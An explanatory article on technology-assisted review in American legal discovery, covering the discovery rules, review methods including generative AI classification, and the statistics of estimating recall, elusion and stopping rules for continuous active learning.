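# Technology-assisted review in legal discovery: guaranteeing recall and limiting the disclosure of non-responsive documents

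## What is technology-assisted review, and what must a producing party find?

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is a method of searching a large collection of documents for a lawsuit. It is part of electronic discovery, or e-discovery, which is the search for and exchange of emails, reports, chat messages and other electronic files before a trial. Software ranks or classifies the documents by how likely they are to fall within the other side's request, so that people need to read only some of them. Usually a lawyer labels a small part of the collection and the software uses those labels to assess the rest, but newer tools work from written instructions. Machine learning was first used for this work around 2005, and in 2012 a federal court in New York became the first court to expressly approve TAR, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

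### The duty to search one's own files

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other's files. The requesting party serves a request for production, which describes the kinds of document it wants, such as all messages about the price of a certain product over three years. The producing party must search its files for these documents and hand them over. Documents within the request are called responsive, and all others are called non-responsive. One party may serve several requests in the same case, each on a different aspect of the dispute (Oard and Webber, 2013, *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*).

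In the federal courts, *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the exchange of documents. Under Rule 34, a request must describe each category of documents with "reasonable particularity". The producing party then has 30 days to answer in writing, though the documents may follow later. If it objects, it must state whether it is withholding responsive material because of the objection.

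Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on six factors: the importance of the issues at stake, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues, and whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit. A court may therefore order a search in a billion-dollar patent case that it would not order in a dispute over one employee's dismissal.

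Within that limit, the producing party's duty is broad. It cannot stop once it has found the important documents, because the federal test is whether a document is relevant to the request, however little it would matter at trial. Other countries require less. In England and Wales, as Oard and Webber described the practice in 2013, a party had to disclose the documents it relied on and those that helped or harmed either side's case. A German litigant could demand only documents that it could identify individually. Completeness and how to measure it became a subject of their own because the American duty is so broad.

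A producing party may withhold some responsive documents. Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, and a related rule protects material that a party prepares for the litigation. A party that withholds such a document must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, normally in a privilege log. If the party produces a privileged document by mistake, it can demand the document back, and the recipient must return, set aside or destroy it. Oard and Webber doubt that this fully repairs the damage, because a lawyer who has read the opponent's strategy may be unable to disregard it. Law firms often review for privilege separately, after deciding which documents are responsive.

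Finally, a lawyer has to sign the response to a request for production. Under Rule 26(g), the signature certifies that, after a "reasonable inquiry", the lawyer believes that the response is consistent with the rules, serves no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. This is a weaker certification than the one for the basic information that parties must volunteer at the start of a case, which the lawyer certifies is "complete and correct". The official committee note of 1983, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), explains that the lawyer certifies a reasonable effort to assure that the client has provided all the responsive documents available to it. The court applies an objective test that considers all the circumstances. If a lawyer certifies improperly and without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction. The rules require a reasonable effort but don't set a percentage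 of the responsive documents that a party has to find.

### One side searches for the other

This arrangement contains a conflict of interest. The requesting party writes its request without seeing the files. The producing party then interprets the request, picks the search method and decides whether each document falls within the request. Because it is searching on behalf of an opponent it wants to defeat, it has a motive to overlook damaging documents. Even an honest party has a motive to search cheaply. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 survey by the RAND research institute in which review accounted for about 73% of what litigants spent on producing electronic documents.

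Only the producing party sees what it leaves out. If an email one would expect to exist is missing from the production, the requesting party cannot tell whether nobody wrote it, the software ranked it too low, a tired reviewer mislabeled it, or someone deliberately withheld it. The rules help somewhat. Rule 26(f) makes the parties confer early and draw up a discovery plan, and Rule 37 treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond, so the requesting party can ask the court to compel a better one. But to argue this well, it needs some sign that documents are missing.

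### Four ways to review a collection

Every review starts with the producing party collecting documents. It chooses the custodians (the people whose files it will gather), the date range and the file types, and sets exact duplicates aside. Until the 1990s, teams of attorneys read everything collected, often on paper and in warehouses, as Keeling, Mangum and colleagues recount in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026). Electronic files made that unaffordable. Oard and Webber report an industry average of 50 documents an hour. At that rate, a million documents would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year.

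The early method was keyword search followed by manual review. Lawyers draw up a list of search terms, which the two sides often negotiate, and software retrieves every document that contains at least one of them. Reviewers read those documents one at a time and code each as responsive or not, and a more senior reviewer usually checks a portion of the coding. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, observe that the reviewers may still read ten non-responsive documents for every responsive one. Documents that contain none of the terms are excluded without anyone reading them.

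The earliest commercial type of TAR, often called TAR 1, replaces the word list with a classifier, a program that learns to sort documents from examples. Reviewers code an initial batch, the seed set. The software finds which features of the language go with each label and predicts a label for every other document. To test the predictions, reviewers also code a separate random sample, the control set, which the software never trains on. If the predictions differ too often from the reviewers' coding, the reviewers code more training documents and repeat the test. Either the lawyers pick the training documents or the software selects those with the least certain predictions. Once further training no longer helps, the lawyers stop training the classifier, use it to score the whole collection and choose a cut-off score. They generally read the documents above the cut-off before producing them,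 but accept the software's prediction for those below it.

Continuous active learning (CAL), which vendors sell as TAR 2.0, retrains the classifier throughout the review. Grossman and Cormack, who developed the method and advocate it, describe a loop that starts with at least one responsive document. An ordinary search engine is a quick way to find one. If one document in a hundred is responsive, a reviewer who draws at random will read a hundred on average to find the first. The software trains on this example and some non-responsive ones, then ranks the uncoded documents. Reviewers code the documents at the top of the ranking, the software retrains on all the coding so far and ranks the remaining documents again, and the cycle repeats. At first most of the documents reviewers see are responsive. That share later falls, and the review ends when the software can find hardly any more responsive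 documents.

A second round of reading is generally unnecessary in CAL, because a person has already coded every document that the review identifies as responsive. The software's ranking still determines what happens to the documents that never reach the top, which are most of the documents in a large collection. Some teams instead have reviewers start with the documents whose classification is uncertain. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that this may train the classifier faster but find the most important documents later.

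Generative AI review uses a written prompt instead of coded examples to instruct the system. A lawyer describes in the prompt what counts as responsive, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, labels each document accordingly. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), a law firm's guide for corporate clients, compares the prompt to the written protocol that human reviewers would receive, and reports that much of the text can be copied from one. The team first tries the prompt on a control set. Reviewers code the same documents without seeing the model's labels, and the lawyer studies the disagreements, rewrites the prompt and tries again. The model also gives a written reason for each label, which makes problems in the prompt easier to find.

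When the model's labels agree well enough with the reviewers', it runs over the whole collection. From then on it doesn't learn from corrections, so a mistake in the prompt affects every document that the faulty instruction applies to. The model's label is final for most documents, unless the team decides to read everything marked responsive. Quinn Emanuel recommends that people decide the borderline documents, using CAL to set the order in which they review them. The procedure is otherwise close to TAR 1. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, treat it as the same workflow with a new classification engine, and the law firm Arnold & Porter takes the same view in *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). If they are right, the established ways of checking a TAR review also apply here.

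### Recall, precision and elusion

Whichever method a party uses, the review divides the collection into the documents it identifies as responsive and the rest, called the null set. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 10,000 responsive ones. A review identifies 12,000 documents as responsive, and 8,000 of those actually are.

| | Responsive | Non-responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
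| Identified as responsive | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Null set | 2,000 | 986,000 | 988,000 |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found (here, 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%). It is the measure closest to the producing party's duty. Precision is the share of the identified documents that are responsive (8,000 of 12,000, or 67%). Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive (1%). Elusion is the share of the null set that is responsive (2,000 of 988,000, or about 0.2%).

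This review missed a fifth of the responsive documents, even though its elusion was only 0.2%. Elusion was low because responsive documents were rare and the null set was very large. If the party had produced no documents at all, elusion would still have been only 1%. An elusion figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the richness of the collection. Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way. The review labeled 994,000 of the million documents correctly, or 99.4%, but a program that called every document non-responsive would have scored 99%.

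Recall depends on what counts as the collection. Suppose a keyword search first cut the million documents to 300,000, keeping 9,000 of the 10,000 responsive ones. A review that found 8,000 could then report a recall of 89% against the reduced set, although its recall against the original collection was 80%. Grossman and Cormack complain that quality checks too often cover only the documents that reviewers saw and ignore those that an earlier cut removed. The broader definition of the null set avoids this. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 patent case, the null set included both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and rejected, according to the law firm Sidley.

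Recall and precision tend to move in opposite directions. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, part of the manual for its software, explains that lowering the cut-off score generally raises recall and lowers precision. At the extreme, a party could produce all 1,000,000 documents and reach a recall of 100% with a precision of 1%. Courts do not accept that as diligence. Oard and Webber point out that courts can punish a party for burying responsive documents under irrelevant ones as well as for withholding them.

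In the example, the two errors also harm different parties. The requesting party does not receive the 2,000 missed documents. The producing party spends time reading the 4,000 false alarms, and if no lawyer removes them before production, the requesting party receives documents it never asked for.

### Finding everything and showing nothing else

A company has good reason to withhold non-responsive documents, which may contain trade secrets, personnel matters, customers' details or information that could lead to another lawsuit. The rules largely allow this. Rule 26(b)(1) entitles the requesting party only to relevant material, and Rule 26(c) lets a court restrict the disclosure of trade secrets even when they are relevant.

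The requesting party, however, has an equally good reason to see the null set, because it wants assurance that the search found everything. In a real case nobody knows the figures in the table's left-hand column, and the direct way to learn whether responsive documents are missing is to read the null set. In the example, that would mean opening 988,000 documents to find 2,000, exposing 493 non-responsive documents for every responsive one recovered. A random sample would expose fewer documents, but in about the same ratio. Either check would mostly reveal documents outside the request, which the producing party does not want to show.

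## How is recall measured, and how certain is the figure?

The parties can only estimate recall, because nobody has read the null set to count the responsive documents in it. They draw a random validation sample of a few hundred or a few thousand documents, have people code it, and extrapolate the result to the rest.

Part of that sample has to come from the null set. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any process that selects some items for attention and drops the rest, and legal discovery is one of their examples. Suppose two collections contain the same documents identified as responsive, but the null set has no responsive documents in one collection and only responsive documents in the other. Someone who codes only the identified documents cannot tell the two collections apart, so the only upper limit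 that person can guarantee on the number of missed documents is the size of the entire null set. A producing party therefore cannot demonstrate completeness by rechecking the documents it is about to hand over, however carefully.

### A random sample of the whole collection

The most direct method is to sample the whole collection, have people code the sample, and look up what the review did with each document. If the sample contains r responsive documents and the review had identified a of them, then

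recall ≈ a / r

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this the plug-in estimate because it uses the recall in the sample as the estimate for the collection. The non-responsive documents in the sample do not affect it.

Another random sample would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method which, over many repeated samples, captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For recall, the usual approximation is

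a/r ± 1.96 × √[ (a/r) × (1 − a/r) / r ]

In this formula, the margin depends on r, the number of responsive documents in the coded sample, and not on the sample's total size. The margin is widest when the estimate is 50%, where a margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 responsive documents. If the estimate is 80%, the same 385 give a margin of 4 points. Lawyers often quote 385 as the size of the whole sample, which Ahmadia and colleagues describe as a common misconception. At 1% richness, a sample of 385 documents would contain about four responsive ones, and with four the estimate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

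The table gives the number of documents that people would have to code to find 385 responsive ones. It also shows the margin of error that a smaller sample of 2,400 documents would give if the recall estimate were 80%.

| Richness | Documents to code for 385 responsive ones | Responsive documents in a sample of 2,400 | Margin at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,540 | 600 | ±3 points |
| 10% | 3,850 | 240 | ±5 points |
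| 5% | 7,700 | 120 | ±7 points |
| 1% | 38,500 | 24 | ±16 points |

At 50 documents an hour, coding 38,500 documents takes 770 hours. Few parties would spend that long checking a review meant to save reading time. Ahmadia and colleagues advise samples of "1,000 to 3,000 or more" when richness is below 10%, but the lower part of that range suits only collections with richness close to 10%. At 1% richness, even 3,000 documents contain only about 30 responsive ones. Ahmadia and colleagues also offer model wording for a report to a court, in which a sample of 1,200 documents gives a recall of 78% with an interval of 74% to 82%. An interval that narrow requires about 410 responsive documents, roughly a third of the sample.

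### The elusion test

An elusion test samples only the null set. If k of the n sampled documents are responsive, elusion is about k/n, and multiplying that by the size of the null set gives the estimated number of missed documents. If none are responsive, the rule of three puts elusion at no more than about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a sample of 300 documents with no responsive ones gives an upper bound of about 1%.

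An elusion of 1% can still mean low recall. In the earlier example of a million documents, the review found 8,000 responsive ones and left a null set of 988,000. If 1% of the null set were responsive, the review would have missed 9,880 documents, and recall would be only 45%. The producing party could find no responsive documents in its sample, pass this test, and still have missed more than half of the responsive documents.

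Even an exact elusion figure does not determine recall, because the two have different denominators:

recall = 1 − (elusion × size of the null set) / (all responsive documents)

In the earlier example, an elusion of 0.2% corresponded to a recall of 80% because the collection held 10,000 responsive documents. If it had held only 4,000, the same elusion would have meant a recall of about 50%. If a party reports only elusion, its opponent cannot tell these cases apart. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against reading an elusion of 3% as a recall of 97%. In their example, elusion is 5% in a null set of 900,000 documents, so 45,000 of the 100,000 responsive documents were missed and recall is 55%.

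To calculate recall from elusion, the party needs either the total number of responsive documents or the number it found. It can estimate the total by sampling the whole collection before the review starts. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a sample from a collection of 500,000 documents gives an estimated richness of 2%, or 10,000 responsive documents. The review then identifies 8,500 documents as responsive. Reviewers code 1,500 documents from the null set of 491,500 and find 10 responsive ones. Estimated elusion is therefore 0.67%, which means about 3,290 missed documents, with an interval from 1,720 to 5,900. Using the estimated total of 10,000, recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

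The article fairly attributes this wide interval to low richness, but the calculation also treats the total of 10,000 as known when it was itself an estimate. If the first sample had also been 1,500 documents, 30 of them would have been responsive, and the total could plausibly lie between about 6,800 and 14,200. The low end of the recall interval, 41%, also oddly implies that only 4,100 of the 8,500 identified documents were responsive, which the party could easily check by sampling them. If the sampling indicated that about 6,700 were responsive, the same elusion sample would put recall between 53% and 80%.

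A small sample can also overstate recall, which favors the producing party. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that such a sample may contain no responsive documents from the part of the collection that the search left out, giving a false impression of perfect recall. In the example with 2,000 missed documents among 988,000, a sample of 500 would contain one of them on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none.

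Choosing which documents to check more cleverly does not remove this difficulty. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a party that missed no responsive documents and wants to prove that it missed fewer than m in a null set of N documents. If someone had instead hidden m responsive documents at random places in that null set, a reviewer who coded T documents would have at most an m × T / N chance of finding any of them. The reviewer therefore cannot reliably tell the clean null set from the one with hidden documents until T is comparable in size to N/m. This is true even if the reviewer chooses each document in light of the previous ones and can also read everything outside the null set.

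An ordinary random sample comes close to this limit. For 95% confidence, the party must code about 3N/m documents and find none of them responsive. To show that fewer than 2,000 responsive documents remain in a null set of 988,000, it must code about 1,480 documents. To show that fewer than 200 remain, it must code about 14,700. The theorem holds however well or badly the software ranks documents. A party that relies on the ranking might need to code fewer, but it would have to justify that reliance.

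### Sampling each part separately

A stratified estimate divides the collection into parts, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. The estimated number of responsive documents in a stratum is its size multiplied by the share of its sample that is responsive. Recall is then the estimated number of responsive documents the review found, divided by the estimated total in the collection. Stratifying gives control over how much coding effort goes to each stratum. A simple random sample of 3,000 documents from the million would include only about 36 of the 12,000 that the review identified as responsive. A stratified sample can take 500 of them and still leave 2,500 for the null set.

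Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018) adopted a protocol of this kind in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, a federal antitrust case in Illinois. Maura Grossman, who helped develop CAL, also signed the order as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to handle part of a case. Under the order, a party that used TAR samples 500 documents that the review identified as responsive, 500 that a person coded non-responsive, and 2,000 that nobody reviewed because the TAR process excluded them. A party that relied on manual review alone has no unreviewed documents, so it samples 500 responsive documents and 2,500 non-responsive ones, for the same total of 3,000.

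Suppose a party that used TAR gets these results:

| Part of the collection | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Coded non-responsive by a person | 200,000 | 500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Not reviewed | 700,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 14,000 |

The table shows that the review found an estimated 90,000 of 114,000 responsive documents, so recall is about 79%. Of the estimated 24,000 it missed, reviewers read and rejected 10,000, and the software never showed them the other 14,000. An elusion test that sampled only the unreviewed documents would not have detected the reviewers' errors.

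The order requires blind coding. The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of which part they came from or how anyone coded them before. An attorney who knows the case and the requests then codes them all. This attorney may have worked on the original review, but must not see the earlier coding.

The requesting party then receives a table that lists all 3,000 documents by number, with the part each came from and the attorney's decisions on responsiveness and privilege. It also gets the recall estimate and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the producing party had not already produced or marked for production. In the example, that is at most 65 new documents. The order doesn't entitle the requesting party to see documents the attorney coded non-responsive, so it must take those decisions on trust, and they have a large effect on the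 estimate. If the attorney had marked 20 of the unreviewed documents responsive instead of 40, estimated recall would have been 84%. Lawyers often disagree about such documents in good faith.

The parties then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review can be adequate with a lower recall or inadequate with a higher one. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important or only repeat what the requesting party already has. If a substantial number of significant documents remain, the producing party must continue the review and, where warranted, repeat the validation. The special master settles disagreements, subject to review by the court.

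The protocol is otherwise careful, but it doesn't require a confidence interval. In the example, the usual approximation gives an interval for recall of about 75% to 83%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 65 missed documents in the sample, because each one represents several hundred others. The interval is this narrow only because more than 11% of the collection is responsive. If instead 0.2% of 988,000 unreviewed documents were responsive, the sample of 2,000 would contain about four missed documents. The interval for recall would then be 61% to 94%, even if the party knew exactly how many responsive documents it had found.

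The approximation itself becomes unreliable when the sample contains so few missed documents. Webber studied intervals that hold their stated confidence on average, and left intervals with guaranteed coverage to later work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide a guaranteed lower limit, calculating recall from the smallest plausible number of relevant documents found and the largest plausible number missed. In their example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 items. A sample of 500 selected items contains 100 relevant ones, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 relevant items found. A sample of 300 excluded items contains none, which gives an upper limit of 853 missed. Together, these limits put recall at 85% or more with 95% confidence, while the plug-in estimate would be 100%. One relevant item among the 300 would reduce the lower limit on recall to 79%, and two would reduce it to 75%.

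The guarantee holds only if the people who code the sample make no mistakes and the party finalizes its search before anyone looks at their codings. If the party uses the sample to find and correct a weakness in the search, it needs a new sample to measure the corrected version. Lewis and colleagues show that, for a similar reason, a party that also uses the sample to decide when to stop the review tends to overstate recall.

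### Recall of which documents?

Every estimate describes recall within the set of documents that the party sampled. The Broiler Chicken order defines that set as the documents left after keyword searches and other culling, and it assumes that the parties have already established that the set is adequate. The estimate therefore excludes responsive documents that matched no keyword.

Overall recall is the product of the recall rates of the two steps. If the keywords keep 70% of the responsive documents and TAR finds 80% of those, overall recall is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, yet the producing party could truthfully report 80% as the recall of TAR.

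The order tries to limit this loss through negotiation. Each side may propose search terms, and the requesting party gets a second chance to add some later in the case. A producing party that objects to a term must support the objection, for example by estimating how many additional responsive and non-responsive documents the term would retrieve. For a few custodians, the requesting party may also propose that TAR run on their email without any keyword search first. These steps may well save responsive documents, but they don't measure how many the keywords discard. Measuring that would require sampling the documents that match no keyword, a group that is usually large and contains few responsive documents, which makes it the most expensive kind to sample. In a 2025 dispute over insulin prices that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, both sides accepted that the TAR model needed validation but disagreed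 about which documents the validation should cover.

Smaller choices also affect the count. The order lets a party leave out the earlier emails in a thread when a later one includes their text, so a long exchange may count as a single document. An attachment to a responsive email counts as a responsive document only if the attachment itself is responsive.

### Defending an AI review with statistics

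Ahmadia and colleagues defend AI review on the basis of such measurements. They argue that a court should ask whether the producing party can measure and explain how well its review performed, regardless of whether people, a classifier or a language model did it. Before starting, the party should write a validation plan that sets out its targets, the acceptable margin of error, the sampling method and the people who will code the sample. They reject the idea that a review is complete at a fixed recall such as 75% or 80%. They also caution against promising the other side a number in advance, because collections vary unpredictably.

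For generative AI review, they recommend two rounds of validation. The first resembles the control-set test that lawyers use to refine a prompt, and happens before the party pays to run the model on the whole collection. They suggest testing a random sample of about 1,000 documents, which the person writing the prompt should not have coded or seen. Testing this early is an advantage over methods that need extensive training first, but the suggested sample size assumes that a large enough share of the collection is responsive. If only 1% is responsive, the sample would contain about ten responsive documents.

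The second round comes at the end, when people may have overruled some of the model's labels and the collection may have changed. The article generally recommends one random sample of everything that went through the review over a stratified sample like the one in Broiler Chicken. In its example, people review 200,000 documents one by one, active learning handles 300,000 and generative AI classifies 500,000. A quarter of the million documents are responsive. A sample of 1,600 contains 400 responsive documents, of which the combined review had found 350, so estimated recall is 87.5%, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

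The article concludes from this that the workflow "performed well across all three methods", but a single combined figure cannot show how well each method performed. About half of the sample, with some 200 responsive documents, would come from the part that generative AI classified. If all 50 missed documents were in that part, the AI's recall would be 75% and the other two methods' recall would be 100%. The article treats separate tests of each method as optional, but a requesting party that distrusts the newest method has good reason to ask for one.

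The article also departs from the Broiler Chicken protocol on blind coding. Under its method, reviewers first code the sample without knowing the original labels. They then re-examine every document on which they disagree with the review, and log any changes they make to their coding. This second look has a sound statistical basis, because small error rates can greatly distort the recall estimate. If the null set contains 986,000 non-responsive documents, a coder who wrongly marks 1% of them responsive would inflate the estimate of missed documents by 9,860. In the example with 8,000 found and 2,000 missed, that would cut estimated recall from 80% to 40%.

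The second look also lets the producing party's own reviewers raise its measured recall. If they reclassified 10 of the 50 missed documents as non-responsive, recall would rise from 87.5% to about 90%. If the producing party disclosed the log, an outsider could see how much of the final figure depends on such changes.

The article lists what a party may choose to disclose: a general description of the workflow, the sampling method and sample size, who coded the sample, the results with their confidence intervals, and any repairs. The article suggests that prompts, training decisions and detailed analyses of errors may qualify for protection as the lawyers' work product. The list does not mention the log, the sampled documents, or a table of individual coding decisions like the one the Broiler Chicken order requires.

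## When can a review stop and still guarantee its recall?

In continuous active learning (CAL), the batches contain fewer and fewer responsive documents as the review goes on. If the producing party stops too early, it misses responsive documents, and if it stops too late, it pays lawyers to read thousands of non-responsive ones. A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for ending the review.

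Most stopping rules are heuristics, which end the review at a sign that usually accompanies high recall, such as a long run of non-responsive documents. The only evidence for them is their record on past collections. A rule with a guarantee, which Lewis and colleagues call a certification rule, uses a random sample to reach a recall target with a stated probability on any collection. If a rule guarantees 80% recall at 95% confidence, at most one random sample in twenty will lead the party to stop below 80%.

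Lewis and colleagues argued in 2021 that the lack of valid guarantees had limited the use of CAL in legal work. At the time, the model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division covered only reviews in which classifier training ends before the main reading begins.

### The knee method

The simplest heuristic is to stop the review after a fixed number of non-responsive documents in a row, often 50 or 200. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, report that this rule often gives low recall or saves little reading.

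Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, proposed a more careful heuristic, the knee method. Imagine a graph of the responsive documents found against the documents read. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, and the bend is the knee. After each batch, the software draws a straight line from the start of the curve to its current end and takes the point of the curve farthest from that line as the knee. It then compares the rate of discovery before and after that point:

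slope ratio = (found before the knee / read before the knee) ÷ ((found since the knee + 1) / read since the knee)

The review stops once people have read at least 1,000 documents and the ratio reaches a bound. The bound is 156 minus the number of responsive documents found so far, but never less than 6, so a review that has found few responsive documents needs a higher ratio to stop. Suppose a review found 1,600 responsive documents among the first 2,000 and only 100 among the next 1,000. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.101, or about 7.9, which is above the bound of 6, so the review stops. A review that found 20 responsive documents among the first 200 and none afterwards has a bound of 136 and would continue to about document 1,560.

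The formula contains no estimate of how many responsive documents remain. In the example with 1,700 found, the slope ratio is the same whether 300 or 2,000 are left, but recall is 85% in the first case and 46% in the second. A review could leave 2,000 behind if, for example, they are badly scanned and the classifier ranks them low.

Cormack and Grossman tested their methods on 555 search topics in eight collections totaling 4.5 million documents, including the emails of two American governors, news stories and hospital records. The knee method met their 70% recall target about as reliably as their guaranteed method and required much less reading.

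The amount of reading this method saves depends heavily on the bound. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested it on 135 medical screening tasks with few relevant papers. With the moving bound, it stopped early in only 17% of the tasks and saved 8% of the reading. With a fixed bound of 2, it saved 75% and still found 91% of the relevant papers on average. A lawyer could not know at the start of a case which bound suited the collection.

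### The target method

In Cormack and Grossman's guaranteed method, reviewers first code documents drawn at random from the whole collection until they have found ten responsive ones, the target set. The party then starts CAL from scratch and keeps the target set hidden from the software and the people running it. The review stops when it has reached all ten.

The guarantee depends on where the ten random documents fall in the order in which a complete review would find all the responsive documents. The party stops below 70% recall only if all ten fall in the first 70% of that order, and the chance of this is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. Cormack and Grossman used a looser approximation and claimed only 70% recall at 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues show that nine documents would be enough for that claim, and that ten guarantee slightly more than 74% recall at the same confidence.

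The proof of the target method's recall guarantee holds for any ranking made without knowledge of the target set. Lewis and colleagues found that, of the earlier stopping rules they examined, only the target method gives a valid guarantee. Bron and colleagues classify it as a heuristic, which is hard to defend given the proof.

The guarantee requires extra reading. At 1% richness, reviewers must code about 1,000 random documents to find ten responsive ones, and at 0.1% about 10,000. The review also tends to run well past its recall target because it must continue until it reaches the last of the ten, which on average lies about 91% of the way through the responsive documents. If a reviewer wrongly codes a non-responsive document as responsive and it becomes one of the ten, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the party may have to read almost the whole collection to reach it.

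### Why stopping at the first good reading fails

One way to avoid that waste is to stop as soon as the sample shows the desired recall. Suppose the party again hides ten responsive documents and wants 80% recall. It stops when the review reaches the eighth, because the estimated recall is then 8/10. Lewis and colleagues call this the point estimate threshold rule and report that practitioners use it widely.

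A party that stops its review on finding the eighth of ten randomly sampled responsive documents reaches an average recall of only 73%, and it stops short of 80% in about 68% of samples. The ten documents divide the full sequence of responsive documents into eleven stretches of equal average length, so the eighth lies on average 8/11 of the way along. In general, stopping at document j of a sample of r responsive ones gives an average recall of about j/(r + 1). With 100 responsive documents in the sample and a stop at the 80th, average recall is less than one point below 80%, but the party still stops short about 56% of the time.

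This is sequential bias. Chance may make any estimate of recall too high or too low. The party keeps reading after every low estimate and stops at the first one that is high enough, so it tends to stop when the sample overestimates recall.

Repeated elusion tests have the same defect. In a common workflow, the party stops when the review seems complete, runs an elusion test and accepts the result if the sample contains no responsive documents. If the test fails, the party uses the sample as training data, reviews more documents and tests again. When elusion is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no responsive documents. If elusion stays near 1% through five rounds, the chance that at least one test passes is about 22%, but the party would report the passing test at 95% confidence.

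The "countdown" method avoids repeated tests but relies on a single uncertain estimate. The party estimates the total number of responsive documents from an initial sample, then reads until it has found the target share of that total. Suppose the true total is 10,000 and the target is 80%. If the estimate is 7,000, the party stops after finding 5,600 responsive documents, at 56% recall. If the estimate is 13,000, the party looks for 10,400, more than exist, and reads the entire collection.

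### The quantile bound

Lewis and colleagues solve the problem with the quantile binomial confidence bound, a rule that fixes a stricter stopping point before the review begins. The party draws random documents from the whole collection and has people code them until the sample contains r responsive ones. It keeps these r documents hidden from the review and calculates a number j from the recall target, the confidence level and r. The review then proceeds in any order and stops when it has found j of the hidden documents.

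To find j, imagine the point at which the review has found exactly 80% of all the responsive documents. Each hidden document has an 80% chance of coming before that point. The number that do so therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The party stops too early only if j or more of them come before the point. So it chooses the smallest j for which

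P(at least j of the r hidden documents lie in the first 80%) ≤ 5%

To guarantee 80% recall with 95% confidence, the sample needs at least 14 responsive documents, and with exactly 14 the review must reach all of them before it stops. The chance that 13 random responsive documents all lie in the first 80% found is 0.8^13, or 0.055, which is slightly above the 5% limit. With 14, the chance is 0.8^14, or 0.044. Cormack and Grossman's target method uses the same rule with a sample of ten responsive documents, all of which the review must reach.

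The party can check its count after every batch without introducing sequential bias, because it has committed to a single document's position and the calculation already accounts for the chance that this document turns up early.

If the sample contains 22 responsive documents, the review may stop after reaching 21 of them. With a larger sample, the review can leave more of the sample's responsive documents unread and stop closer to its recall target. The table uses Lewis and colleagues' values of j, the number of the sample's r responsive documents that the review must reach, for 80% recall at 95% confidence. The average recall is j/(r + 1).

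| Responsive documents in the sample (r) | Number the review must reach (j) | Average recall at the stop | Documents to code at 10% richness | Documents to code at 1% richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 140 | 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 220 | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 1,580 | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 4,570 | 45,700 |

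Every row guarantees at least 80% recall, but larger samples reduce the overshoot. Overshoot can be expensive because the last responsive documents are usually far apart in the ranking. Lewis and colleagues add that a litigant who would prefer not to produce any documents gains nothing by handing over 90% of the responsive ones when only 80% are required.

Whether a larger sample saves work depends on the collection. With a million documents at 1% richness, raising r from 22 to 158 means coding 13,600 more random documents and lowers average recall by about six points, or 640 responsive documents. The larger sample saves work only if reviewers would have had to read more than about 21 documents for each of those 640.

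Enlarging a small sample can make the review longer. The review must reach every responsive document in a sample of 21, just as it must with 14, so it tends to run longer with 21. With 23 to 29, it may leave only one unread, and each document added within that range raises both the coding cost and the expected recall. The number it may leave unread next rises at 30.

Lewis and colleagues measured how many document readings these reviews required, using about 160,000 Reuters news stories, nine subject categories and 100 random samples of each size. In one category, the longest review with a sample of 14 required 14 times as many readings as the longest with a sample of 30. In a difficult category with 3% richness, one review with a sample of 14 covered almost the whole collection and required 152,324 readings, including the sample. A sample of 129 gave the lowest worst-case total for that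 category. The smallest sample was best for stories about Algeria, because the software found all of them within 6,400 documents, while finding each random example took about 410 non-responsive readings. The totals might differ for documents from a lawsuit, but the guarantee would still hold because it rests on the mathematics of sampling.

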